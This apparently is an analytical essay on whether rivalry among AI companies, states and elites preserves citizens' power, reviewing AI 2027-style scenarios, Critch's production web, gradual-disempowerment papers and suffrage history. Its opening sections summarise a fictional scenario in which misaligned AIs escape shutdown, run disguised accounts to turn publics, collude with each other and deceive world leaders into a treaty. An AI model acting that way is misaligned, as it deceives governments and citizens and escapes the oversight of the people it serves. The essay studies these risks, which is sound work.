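After Agent-4 escapes, it offers its services to the leaders of several dozen countries, telling them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. Washington threatens trade restrictions against any government that hosts Agent-4, but it also sets aside 15 percent of US AI computing power for governments that accept inspections of their data centers. It gives its closest allies, including Japan, Germany and France, votes on the most important decisions about AI.

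This courting works on many countries, but the offers go to governments, because governments control the data centers and can decide whether Agent-4 runs there. Ordinary people in those countries have nothing that either side needs, though Agent-4 does use tens of thousands of disguised online accounts to turn them against the United States. Some of the benefits might still reach them if their rulers have to win elections.

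More than a dozen countries, including India, Brazil and Russia, choose Agent-4 instead. They start by giving it minor tasks, but as tension with the United States grows, some give it their cyberdefense and police work, and many let it choose targets for drones and missiles. Their leaders fear that countries that hold back will fall behind. Within weeks, competition among states has brought governments better offers, but it has also led some to hand their defenses to a system that is working against them.

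### A bargain among AI systems

Agent-4 has an ally in Deep-2, DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned. Each would betray the other if it could seize power alone, but neither can, so they keep cooperating despite the rivalry between China and the United States. Their alliance is a reason to doubt that several AI powers will keep each other in check, because rival states' AI systems may have more in common with one another than with the people they work for.

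In December, Iran attacks an Elaris data center with drones, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI keeps advancing. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone force but goes no further, partly on Elara-3's advice. Agent-4 and Deep-2 had put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent, and they expect Elara-3 to surpass them soon, so they contact it directly and propose a deal.

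The three systems agree to leave Earth to Elara-3 and divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50 percent, Agent-4 gets 25 percent, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25 percent for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of China's leaders.

The weaker side gets three-quarters of space because it is more willing to fight. If Elara-3 had a 90 percent chance of winning everything in a war, accepting a quarter would make sense only if a quarter were worth at least 90 percent as much as the whole, leaving aside the people the war would kill. A quarter might well be worth that much to humans who want to go on living on Earth. Elara-3 shares their caution and their horror of mass death, while its opponents have neither. Valuing human lives can therefore put an aligned AI at a disadvantage in bargaining.

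A deal is worth little if either side can break it later. At first the parties rely on crude measures that inspectors can check. They shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between many of the remaining chips, at great cost to the economy. Over the following year they replace these measures with a new AI, Consensus-1, which runs on most of the world's AI chips and enforces the terms. Steven compares this to citizens accepting a government so that their neighbors can't rob them.

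Human governments take part in the arrangement on unequal terms. Elara-3 tells the White House everything. The leaders of China and of the countries that host Agent-4 hear only about an arms-control treaty, not the division of space. They sign because they think the treaty is narrower than it is, the AI systems are far better at deceiving them than they are at detecting deception, and the alternative appears to be war. Elara-3 later helps overthrow China's government and other authoritarian regimes, whose AI allies have betrayed them. American voters don't learn the terms either, since only the highest levels of their government know them.

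The world that follows has robots, fusion power and a basic income for everyone. The story began with three American companies and a strong Chinese competitor, and it ends with a world government led by the United States. Citizens are comfortable, but the bargain gives them no way to replace the people or systems in charge.

The close resemblance between this outcome and *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending surprised Steven. He had tried an ending without Consensus-1, and another in which it upheld the interests of many nations, but ran into problems with both. He took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, and doesn't know whether the resemblance reflects something real or his own lack of imagination. The two stories come from one team and both assume very fast progress, so they are weak evidence that AI powers tend to end up under a single enforcer. Steven also thinks the deal could plausibly have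 collapsed into world war, and he made it hold largely because that version was easier to work out.

Kokotajlo, the first author of *AI 2027*, likes the scenario but thinks its move from upheaval to a grand treaty is a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic. He suggests that the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or that a third world war might have broken out. He still takes the treaty seriously because similar things often happen in the exercises his team runs, in which people play the governments and companies. He also concedes that Agent-4 gave up too easily in *AI 2027*.

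### What people keep in a slower story

In Laine's story, developers learn to control their AI systems' goals, and no single company or country takes over. The United States and China dominate by the 2030s, with lesser powers around them. Because the AI systems do what their owners tell them, anything citizens lose, they lose to other people or to competition.

Citizens lose their leverage slowly. Around 2030, office workers in rich countries mostly supervise AI, and many do only a few hours of work a day. Companies stop hiring but seldom fire people in large numbers, because some employees turn out to know things nobody wrote down and mass firings provoke online mobs and angry politicians. The European Union requires companies to keep people involved in many decisions. But competition from fully automated companies, some in countries without such rules, keeps increasing the pressure to drop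 human oversight.

Votes still have an effect because parties compete for them. In 2032 American workers are beginning to lose their jobs to robots, and the Republicans keep the White House after promising to make ordinary people the owners of robot businesses. Their law, the PROSPER Act, stops manufacturers from selling consumer services directly and gives local owners licenses for small territories. Someone in Prescott, Arizona, can borrow from the government, buy ten plumbing robots and live off the income. But the law does less for voters than promised. The best-connected families soon control most of the licenses, and only a small fraction of Americans own anything that earns much.

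Competition with the United States makes life harder for Chinese citizens. In 2034 the Communist Party tells them to accept stagnant living standards, at about $37,000 per person, while the state invests heavily in robots. Even two years earlier, the party might have worried about unrest, but AI now censors nearly every digital message, and the party has been automating the army so that it no longer depends on soldiers' loyalty.

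By the late 2030s people's lives depend heavily on where they live.

| Place | What most people still have | Why |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Votes and reasonable comfort | Elections continue, the economy is enormous, and leaders think of themselves as defenders of freedom |
| China | A guaranteed living standard and the freedom to have children, under permanent party control | The party commits itself to this after an internal struggle |
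| European Union | State payments in return for largely ceremonial work | Interest groups fight for privileges for their own members |
| Many poorer autocracies | Food and constant surveillance, and sometimes not even food | The ruler's wishes, with some pressure from the superpowers |
| India, Bangladesh and Brazil | An economy run by people | These countries ban robots and neural networks and close themselves to most trade |

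Only in the first row do citizens clearly have something that a power holder needs. American outrage at atrocities in Venezuela in 2036 leads the president to overthrow its government, but by then doing so takes little more than an order. China guarantees each person a generous income, equivalent to about $40,000 a year. The party adopts this guarantee after mass starvation in North Korea has shown what a ruler with robots can do to people, and Chinese citizens cannot enforce it.

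Laine explains these outcomes mainly by how leaders see themselves. In a reply to a reader, he compares them to British elites of the 1700s. According to one historian, those elites turned against slavery more because it offended their idea of Britain as a free country than because of arguments about slaves' welfare. Self-image can protect people who have no leverage, but it can also fade. In the story, American leaders feel less obligation to the public once they sense that their position no longer depends on the public.

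Treating citizens decently would at least take only a small share of a government's resources. Laine expects that by 2040 world manufacturing output will be over a thousand times that of 2025, and that governments will find it hard to spend more than 1 percent of their resources on people. One percent of that output would still be more than ten times everything the world's factories made in 2025.

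Laine and one of his readers disagree about whether rivals could spare even 1 percent for their citizens. The reader argued that a state can keep its values while giving up very little growth. If two countries could each double their economies every year, and one gave up 1 percentage point of growth to support its citizens, its economy would be about 5 percent smaller than the other's after ten years. That gap would matter only if the two were very evenly matched. Laine replied that smarter competitors would leave less room for such choices. His story is closer to the reader's view on superpowers, which keep supporting their people, and closer to his own on companies.

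The superpowers also make a deal in space. In 2037 each launches weapons at the other's unoccupied factories on Mars, and while the weapons are on their way, AI diplomats agree to divide the solar system between the two countries. Unlike Agent-4 and Deep-2, these diplomats work for their governments. Their deal prevents a war but gives the public no say in what either country builds in its half.

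In Laine's scenario, AI systems make effectively all the important decisions by 2040, including many that people officially still make. The owners no longer understand how their wealth is growing, but they have no reason to stop it. Any who held back would lose out to others who didn't, a mechanism that is also central to AI researcher Andrew Critch's stories of multipolar failure. Most people are powerless by then, even though every AI system follows its instructions.

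## How could competition disempower people without anyone intending it?

Four years before Laine's story, Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) described how people could lose control to companies that nobody had designed to harm them. It is the most detailed version of the delegation claim. A multipolar failure is a disaster for humanity that results from competition among many actors, with no single culprit. Most of Critch's examples are versions of one story, which he calls the production web.

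### The production web

In the story, competing tech companies sell "management assistant" software that analyzes a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let it run their staff directly and even settle disputes between colleagues. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers, including some chief executives. Companies that keep human managers decide more slowly and fall behind, so their owners adopt the software too.

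The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another because they negotiate fastest. Companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities trade with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually, as a group, these companies can operate without outside input. One of them develops an AI engineer that improves the management software, and within a few years software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of these companies. The workers leave with very generous retirement packages and can no longer threaten to strike.

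People can still take their business elsewhere or go to court, but neither helps much. Goods are plentiful and very cheap, so customers have little reason to leave. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without the records they would need. Antitrust courts look for harm to consumers, and consumers seem to be doing well. Even the companies' board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content.

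Each company tries, roughly, to maximize production in its industry, but nobody can tell its exact goals from its software. By the time people agree that these goals conflict with their survival, the companies' facilities are well defended and supply people's basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone. They use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't, until humans die out.

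People grow richer while they lose their leverage, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Anyone who wanted to organize resistance would have to do it while prices were falling and before anyone had been harmed.

Critch also describes a faster version, in which automated organizations try to win the public over because they still need people not to oppose them. One of them builds free solar-powered homes, reaching 100,000 a day by the end of the first year. Homeowners, whose houses have lost value, receive free cars and yachts so that they won't support regulation. In the second year, three of the organizations divide the Earth into sectors and cover it with factories, and the gifts have given people no way to object.

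### A process that doesn't depend on who takes part

Critch calls the mechanism behind these stories a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to continue no matter who carries out its parts. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave the group.

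Critch illustrates the point by changing who does what in the production web. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. Some countries then attract the companies with looser rules and grow rapidly. Stricter countries either loosen their own rules or become less important. When citizens ask their governments to shut the web down, the governments find they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

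The ending is the same each time because whenever a company slows down so that people can decide, a faster competitor takes its business. But an author can make any number of versions end the same way, so they explain the idea without showing that real economies work like this.

The idea also applies to war. Suppose two countries build systems to detect attacks by each other. The systems either retaliate automatically or alert human teams who have orders to retaliate whenever an attack is reported. In both cases, a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. The human teams could refuse in principle, but their orders leave them nothing to decide. Including people in the process adds little human control if their job is to approve whatever the systems report.

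If Critch is right, aligning or shutting down one company's AI won't be enough, because another company will take its place. He wants developers to build AI that strongly prefers human survival, and governments and companies to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level. He doesn't think all competitive processes are bad, and he supports a proposed market in which regulators would compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

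### Where would a loyal AI act against its owners?

In the discussion under the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why shareholders would do so badly if each company's AI truly served them. He argued that such a company would also automate everything, trade with the others and produce as efficiently as it could, but would give the proceeds to its shareholders to spend on food, clean water or anything else. If oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure oxygen as electricity for its factories, and would have warned the board long before the shortage. Christiano thought that companies that did none of this had misaligned AI in the ordinary sense.

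Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that boards might give it up little by little. At first, the automated chief executive checks in with its board regularly. The check-ins slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them. It warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree on a limit, and Critch pointed to antitrust law as one obstacle. He also warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

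That calculation assumes that errors build up uncorrected, but an AI that cared about what its board really wanted would try to correct them. Christiano answered that a system that keeps its board happy day to day while drifting ever further from what the board wants is a central example of misalignment.

They also disagreed about how much of a disadvantage it is to care about people. Suppose most owners reinvest 99 percent of their income and one owner reinvests 95 percent, spending the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that this owner's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If everyone earns the same return, this owner's wealth grows almost 6,900-fold over that period, so the share falls by only about 31 percent.

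Critch agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run, but he worried about small advantages early on. In his example, a faction that cares only about efficiency grows within one of two rival cultures, too slowly to alarm the leaders of either. That culture pulls ahead, and the other copies the faction's methods. The two efficient factions then cooperate with each other better than the cultures they came from. Christiano asked why the factions would cooperate better, since a company that freely shared its know-how with foreign competitors would normally lose out to one that sold it, and the two did not reach agreement.

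Much of the remaining dispute is about how much human checks on AI slow a company down, and for how long. Critch's story depends on the checks slowing a company enough for competitors to overtake it, and on that slowdown lasting. If better alignment soon makes the checks quick, the story's outcome would require seriously misaligned AI. If careful checking always takes time, boards could lose control even of an AI that followed every instruction, because they had instructed it to stop consulting them.

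Christiano's argument offers citizens much less reassurance than it offers shareholders. A company perfectly loyal to its owners would send them its profits and could still dismiss its workers. Christiano acknowledged that the present economy serves investors and managers better than the median line worker. Even if he is right about the companies, most people could lose their leverage while the owners keep theirs.

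### From companies to states and culture

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) extend this argument to states and culture. They argue that gradual improvements in AI could weaken people's influence as voters, buyers and workers, even without a sudden jump in ability or a coordinated takeover. They expect decision-makers at all levels to face pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist to be replaced by those who don't.

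Inside a government, the pressure might begin with advice, as politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, then how to write them, and then what the existing law means. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could become permanent. Officials come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more of it. People get less practice at making decisions and lose the knowledge and standing they would need to challenge the AI's decisions, until they can't take the work back even if they want to.

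In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's coauthors, argued that if 30 or 40 percent of people had no job and plenty of time to protest, a government that allowed as much disruption as today's governments do would collapse. The government would also no longer need people to move around freely for work, so it would have less reason to tolerate protest. Voters could elect a different party, but that party would face the same foreign competition and unrest.

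According to Kulveit and colleagues, harmful beliefs have been kept in check because groups whose beliefs ruined their members' health or stopped them from working tended to lose out to other groups. If AI systems do the work and produce most of what people read and watch, a harmful belief can spread even if its followers do badly. The economy and the state can reinforce this shift. For example, automated companies can fund campaigns for looser rules while popular stories present delegating to AI as progress.

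People might begin to lose influence while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. A team may let its AI make judgments that its human members would reject on reflection, yet still outperform people working without AI. More and more important work would then reflect values that none of the team's human members hold.

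Delegation doesn't have to disempower people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or take the authority back. For example, a city that lets AI time its traffic lights gives up very little control if the council can switch the system off next week.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. In their account, the feedback loops all make the problem worse, and society slides toward disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think AI will do, perhaps before it happens, much as depositors can bring down a sound bank because they believe it will fail. Movements for and against AI could slow the process, reverse it or send different countries in different directions. This is a good reason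 to doubt predictions of a smooth decline, but a weaker reason to expect citizens to win, since Duvenaud also predicts conflict and expects the government to suppress it.

### Davidson's critique and the replies

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that the most convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or leave some people in power. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. A few dozen people lead the most important countries and AI companies. If alignment works, truthful AI advisers can warn these leaders that they are about to lose control. The leaders will deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and a gradual process gives them time to respond. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme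 power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Kulveit replied that leaders often serve the institutions they officially control. The British government collects taxes in the King's name, through an agency that grew out of medieval customs collection, but the King has very little say over the money. Government AI might likewise serve the state without serving the president or the voters. Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power unnoticed. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and later kings gave up power with that example in mind. The history therefore gives little support to the idea that rulers will lose power without noticing.

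Another of Kulveit's coauthors suggested that leaders could see the danger and accept it. A president might agree to let an AI take over in a century in exchange for wealth and power until then. Leaders who refused such bargains would have to compete with those who accepted them. Davidson answered that an AI which then ignored human interests would be misaligned, so this scenario still depends on the condition he had named.

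The disagreement about ordinary people is narrower. Davidson accepts that citizens may lose their leverage along with their work, and that power may concentrate among owners, executives and officials without any of them plotting to seize it. People who lived on investments or state payments would also be more vulnerable than workers are now, because they might be unable to earn a wage if they lost that income.

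### The delegation game

A simple game can show why two governments might both give up human control even though neither wants to. East and West are rival states, and each must decide whether its officials keep a veto over AI decisions or leave those decisions entirely to AI. The invented numbers represent how well each government does overall, counting both its strength against its rival and its ability to stop bad decisions.

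| | West keeps vetoes | West delegates |
|---|---|---|
| East keeps vetoes | East 3, West 3 | East 1, West 4 |
| East delegates | East 4, West 1 | East 2, West 2 |

If West keeps its vetoes, East gets 4 by delegating and 3 by keeping its own. If West delegates, East gets 2 by delegating and 1 by keeping its vetoes. East does better by delegating in both cases, and so does West. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both delegate and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both kept their vetoes.

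A penalty for delegating changes the outcome if it is greater than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, a government that delegates alone gets 2.5 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get if both kept their vetoes. If both delegate, each gets 0.5, which is less than the 1 it would get by keeping its vetoes while the other delegates. So both keep their vetoes. But if inspectors catch only a quarter of violations, the penalty has to be greater than 4. A national government can fine companies, but no higher authority can fine East and West.

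Unreliable AI discourages governments from delegating decisions to it, just as a penalty would. If delegating would make a government lose more than 1 through AI mistakes, it will keep human vetoes even without a treaty. This protection disappears as AI becomes more reliable, unless people value the vetoes for other reasons.

Verification helps by letting each government make its promise conditional. East agrees to keep its vetoes as long as West does, and inspectors watch both. If East delegates, West sees it and follows, so East can't keep its payoff of 4. The choice is now between payoffs of 3 each and 2 each. But inspectors may not be able to see enough. Davidson imagines one country's AI needing to examine all of another's training data and code to be sure nothing is hidden. The second country refuses because the inspector might pass its secrets to the first.

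Repeated play can support the same bargain without a formal treaty. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *d* of another, and that each government keeps its vetoes until the other delegates, then delegates forever. Keeping the bargain earns 3 in every round, while breaking it earns 4 once and 2 in every round after that. The bargain holds when

3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*),

which means that *d* must be at least 1/2. Even then, both governments could distrust each other from the start and delegate in every round.

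Slow detection makes the bargain harder to keep. If a government needs *n* rounds to notice that its rival has delegated, the condition becomes *dⁿ* ≥ 1/2. If the chance of another round after each one is 90 percent (*d* = 0.9), the bargain holds with a delay of six rounds but not seven.

Mutual restraint also fails if either side expects the competition to end soon. A government that believes it is close to a decisive strategic advantage has little to fear from later retaliation. Rivals who expect an intelligence explosion to produce a single winner may therefore delegate to AI fastest, even while they are evenly matched.

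In the discussion under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's coauthors says the main open question is whether AI would make such bargains easier or harder. Suppose several neighboring governments are in an arms race and each has a highly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might find a settlement that people had missed. They might also rush to make threats they couldn't take back, or the weaker ones might reject a complicated deal for fear it would eventually leave their side powerless. The coauthor isn't certain which would happen.

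### Would a few rich rivals feel enough pressure?

Competition forces a company to delegate only if the company can't afford to refuse. Suppose human vetoes cost 5 percent of revenue. A company with a 2 percent profit margin would lose money and might go bankrupt unless it dropped them, while one with a 40 percent margin would still have 35 percent left. The production web scenario is therefore most convincing in industries with many competitors and thin margins, and less so where a few very profitable companies dominate.

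The outcome changes if falling behind does less harm. Suppose a company or country is rich enough to get 2.5 instead of 1 when it keeps its vetoes and its rival delegates. Keeping them now earns more than the 2 it would get by delegating too. Delegating alone still earns 4, so one side may delegate, but competition no longer forces both to. If each side's position were so secure that delegating alone earned less than 3, both would keep their vetoes.

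Carl Shulman made a similar argument about governments in the discussion of Critch's post. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China then produced about two-fifths of world output. They were few enough to bargain, rich enough to accept some loss of efficiency, and strong enough to control companies on their territory. He expected their leaders to act if truthful AI warned them that competition was about to kill them. He still thought it possible, though unlikely, that the United States and China would wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks.

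Critch was less confident. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10 percent chance this century that two or more cultures would give up control of their technology step by step until humanity died out. He estimated at most about a 3 percent chance that a single power would take over the world. Both figures are personal judgments, and the first is for extinction, which is much worse than citizens losing their leverage.

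Military rivalry could put pressure even on rich states. A company can survive with a smaller market share, but a government may fear that a small disadvantage in hacking or missile defense will make it lose everything. In the game, this fear lowers the payoff for holding out alone. A government that could easily afford human vetoes might still decide that they take too long in a war.

A few large, profitable rivals probably face too little pressure to make their leaders give up their own control, unless they fear a military defeat or misjudge their AI. Much less pressure is enough to make those leaders remove other people's vetoes. In the game, only the governments of East and West have scores, not their citizens. A minister who replaces ten thousand officials with AI removes ten thousand people who could have refused an order, and may count that as a benefit. East and West could agree to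 keep humans in charge of their missiles, verify this perfectly, and still automate their police.

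## Has rivalry within a country made rulers share power with citizens?

The spread of the vote is some of the best historical support for the claim that rivals for power court citizens. About 12 percent of men in the United Kingdom could vote before the Reform Act of 1832, about 55 percent could after the act of 1884, and nearly all adults could by 1928. Each time, a parliament elected by a smaller group chose to give the vote to a larger one. Scholars disagree about why. The elite may have feared a revolution, some of its members may have been tired of a corrupt system that mostly served others, or its parties may have wanted new voters.

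The reason rulers shared power matters for a country with advanced AI. A government with robot police may have little to fear from a crowd, but a party that needs 51 percent of the vote still needs the votes of people without jobs as much as anyone else's.

### Fear of revolution

A rich elite that fears a revolt can offer the poor money, but the poor know the elite can stop paying once the threat passes. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the vote solved this problem. If the poor are a majority and can vote, they can keep taxing the rich after the threat has passed, so they have less reason to revolt now.

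In their model, the poor would gain from a revolution only in some years, perhaps because of a war or a slump. Suppose a poor family has 10 a year, or 16 with the largest transfer the government can raise. After a revolution it would have 14 a year, since the fighting would destroy some of the country's wealth. If revolution threatens in one year out of four and the elite pays only in those years, the family averages 11.5. It would rather revolt, so the elite has to offer the vote, which brings the family 16 every year. If revolution threatens in three years out of four, the family averages 14.5, and the elite can stay in power by paying only in those years.

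This means workers who are always ready to revolt are less likely to get the vote than workers who seldom are. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains what happened in Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century. Its government responded with a welfare state. German men could vote, but parliament couldn't appoint ministers, and full democracy came only in 1919. South Korea and Taiwan also responded to the threat of communism with economic benefits instead of political power. South Korea redistributed half its farmland, and neither country became a democracy until much later.

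The main evidence for the theory is timing. Riots spread through rural England in 1830, two years before the first Reform Act, and broke out in London's Hyde Park in 1866, a year before the second. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first act, told parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Sweden's conservatives gave way in 1918, after revolution in Russia and amid workers' protests at home. Enlightenment ideas had circulated in Europe for a century or so by then, so they can't easily explain why elites gave way when they did.

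Rivalry plays almost no part in this account. The model treats the elite as a single player, which shares power because the poor can threaten it with revolution. That threat doesn't depend on the poor being useful workers. If automated police could defeat any uprising, the threat would never arise, and the elite in the model would neither pay the poor nor share power. As a possible exception, von Knebel suggests that autonomous weapons may spread to groups outside government and keep rulers afraid. But the same weapons would also reach people who wanted them for other purposes.

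### A divided elite

Historians disagree about how close Britain came to revolution. The Chartists, a mass movement for workers' votes, planned a large demonstration for April 1848, but it had little effect. The day after it, Prince Albert wrote, "We had our revolution yesterday, and it ended in smoke."

Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* that many members of the elite wanted reform for their own reasons. Politicians with few voters to please could win elections by giving money and jobs to those who might switch sides. Everyone else in the elite paid for this and got little back.

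Suppose there are 100 voters, 40 of whom might switch sides, and politicians have 100 units to spend. They can give each swing voter a favor worth 2.5, or build sewers worth 1.5 to every resident. Swing voters prefer the favors, so politicians offer favors and the other 60 voters get nothing. If the vote is extended to 400 people, 160 of whom might switch sides, the favors shrink to about 0.6 each, so even the swing voters prefer sewers. The 60 original voters who got nothing now get 1.5 each. A majority of the original voters therefore gains from sharing power, even if the poor pose no threat.

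Sewers became more valuable as British cities grew. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832, and life expectancy in large provincial cities was 29 years in the 1830s. Epidemics that began in the poor east of London spread to the richer west, so middle-class voters needed drains that served their poorer neighbors too.

Public spending changed largely as this theory predicts. Local governments' share rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, clean water and paved roads. Spending on poor relief fell from 2 percent of national output in 1820 to less than 1 percent for most of the rest of the century, which would be surprising if the elite had extended the vote as a promise to redistribute.

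Acemoglu and Robinson can reply that redistribution came later. Working-class men became a majority of urban voters only after 1867, and taxes rose from 8 percent of national output in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927. The fall in poor relief is therefore stronger evidence about the reform of 1832 than about the later ones. Lizzeri and Persico don't deny that unrest helped, and they present their theory as a complement to the one based on the threat of revolution.

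In this account, the new voters matter because there are enough of them to make bribery too expensive, not because they work or fight, so the mechanism could survive automation as long as votes decide who governs. But the elite also has to want something that it can't easily buy for itself. Rich people with private water supplies and private doctors would gain less from public health spending. Some factory owners may also have supported reform because they wanted public schools to educate their workers, and automation would remove that reason.

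### Parties looking for voters

Women's suffrage is the best test of whether votes alone are enough to make rulers share power, because women didn't take up arms to win it. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, finds that in about 44 percent of countries women gained the vote gradually, after some men already had it. She argues that politicians in these countries supported reform when they faced serious competition and expected women to vote for their party.

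Suppose a party has the support of 48 of 100 voters, and another 40 people have no vote. If 60 percent of those 40 would support the party, giving them all the vote would bring its total to 72 out of 140, just over half. The party would gain as much whether the 40 were steelworkers or unemployed.

This helps explain why some parties changed their minds so quickly. In 1939 the Liberal Party in Québec hoped that women's votes would help it win. Chile's conservatives expected to do well among women because of the Catholic Church's influence. In 1917 and 1918 Canada's conservatives saw that reform was coming and wanted the credit. Across 32 countries in Europe, Latin America and Central Asia, the heads of state who presided over reform were almost evenly split between left, center and right.

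Suffragists were important too, because they gave politicians information about how women might vote and an organization that could bring them to the polls. Teele's *Forging the Franchise* compares the United States, France and the United Kingdom, and concludes that competition led to reform where suffragists had built a movement across social divides and allied with parties.

Competition at home can't explain women's suffrage in the 28 percent of countries where a conqueror or colonial power imposed it. Parties could also be wrong about whom women would support. Teele and Morgan-Collins, in *Re-examining the Gender Gap in the Era of Women's Suffrage*, studied five of the first countries to let women vote and found that support for Liberal and Labour parties rose in four of them.

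Competition for votes explains men's suffrage less well. Benjamin Disraeli, a Conservative leader, helped defeat a modest extension of the vote in Britain in 1866, then passed a more radical one in 1867. He may have hoped that grateful workers would vote Conservative. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt it, because his law increased the electorate by 145 percent in the towns but only 45 percent in the counties, where his party was strong. They think both parties saw reform as inevitable and tried to limit the damage to themselves.

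Even so, a party that needs votes has a reason to court people it doesn't need for anything else. Politicians court retired people because they vote, even though most of them neither work nor fight. But retired people live in countries that still depend on younger citizens to work and fight, so we can't tell from their influence whether elections would survive if a government needed nobody.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

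A dictator can also face rivals, and selectorate theory tries to explain dictators and elected leaders in the same way. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) set out the mathematics, and the same team's book, *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), tested the theory. The selectorate, *S*, is the set of people with a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, *W*, is the smallest number of them whose support can keep the leader in power. In a democracy, *S* is the electorate, and the voting rules determine *W*. In a one-party state, *S* might be the party's members and *W* a few generals and officials.

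A ruler can reward supporters with private favors, such as bribes and monopolies, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean water and fair courts. In an example from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a ruler has $1,000, enough to pay for a public good worth $20 to each person. If the ruler needs only 10 supporters, each could get $100 in private favors instead, so the supporters prefer favors. If the ruler needs 100, each could get only $10, so they prefer the public good. The table compares the cost of giving every supporter $20 worth of benefits through private favors and through public goods.

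| Supporters needed (*W*) | Cost in private favors | Cost as a public good | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $200 | $1,000 | Favors |
| 50 | $1,000 | $1,000 | No difference |
| 100 | $2,000 | $1,000 | Public good |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 | Public good |

Each additional supporter the ruler has to please adds to the cost of favors. The public good costs the same however many people enjoy it, so its cost per supporter falls from $100 to $1 as the number of supporters grows.

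The ruler has to pay supporters only because a rival might win them over. But supporters who defect can't be sure that the rival will keep them after taking power. In the model, each defector's chance of a place in the new coalition is *W*/*S*, the number of supporters a ruler needs divided by the number of people they could be drawn from. If a ruler needs 10 supporters from a pool of 20, the chance is 50 percent. With a pool of 1,000, it falls to 1 percent, so supporters stay loyal for much less and the ruler keeps the difference. A rigged election can work like this, since everyone votes but only a few people's support counts. Under such a system, having rivals may not do ordinary citizens much good.

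AI could reduce *W* in an autocracy by replacing the soldiers and officials whose support a ruler needs. If *W* fell from 100 to 10 in the example, the ruler would switch from public goods to favors. In a democracy, *W* depends on votes, so automation wouldn't reduce it unless somebody changed the rules or ignored the election result.

Cheaper public services would help citizens in either case. If AI cut the cost of the public good from $1,000 to $100, the public good would become cheaper than private favors for any ruler who needed more than five supporters. But if AI also made private favors cheaper by the same factor, the threshold would stay at 50 supporters, so wealth alone doesn't make this ruler more generous to the public.

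### Does the evidence support selectorate theory?

Democracies tend to have large winning coalitions, which makes it hard to tell whether coalition size or something else about democracy helps citizens. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) found that the statistical method used in the book *The Logic of Political Survival* counted any effect shared by coalition size and democracy as an effect of coalition size alone. When they corrected this, 33 of 70 results either lost statistical significance or reversed direction. The book had linked the largest coalitions to about 13.5 extra years of life expectancy, more than four times the corrected estimate.

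The scholars who proposed the theory accepted the criticism of their method but used new tests to argue that coalition size still predicts public goods. Their measure of coalition size was crude, since it put every country's coalition into one of five sizes. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) builds another measure from a large database on democracy and compares it with eight standard indicators across 30 measures of government policy.

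*W* is hardest to measure in autocracies. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* calls the theory "a blunt instrument" for understanding them, because many have no meaningful rules about who chooses the leader. If nobody can say how many supporters a dictator needs today, it will be hard to measure how far AI has reduced that number.

The dispute also matters for democracies. If citizens benefit mainly from a free press, independent courts or organized parties, a government that weakened those institutions could serve citizens badly even if it kept universal suffrage. The argument about favors and public goods may be right but explain only a modest part of why democracies treat people better.

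### Rivals who colluded, fought or took votes away

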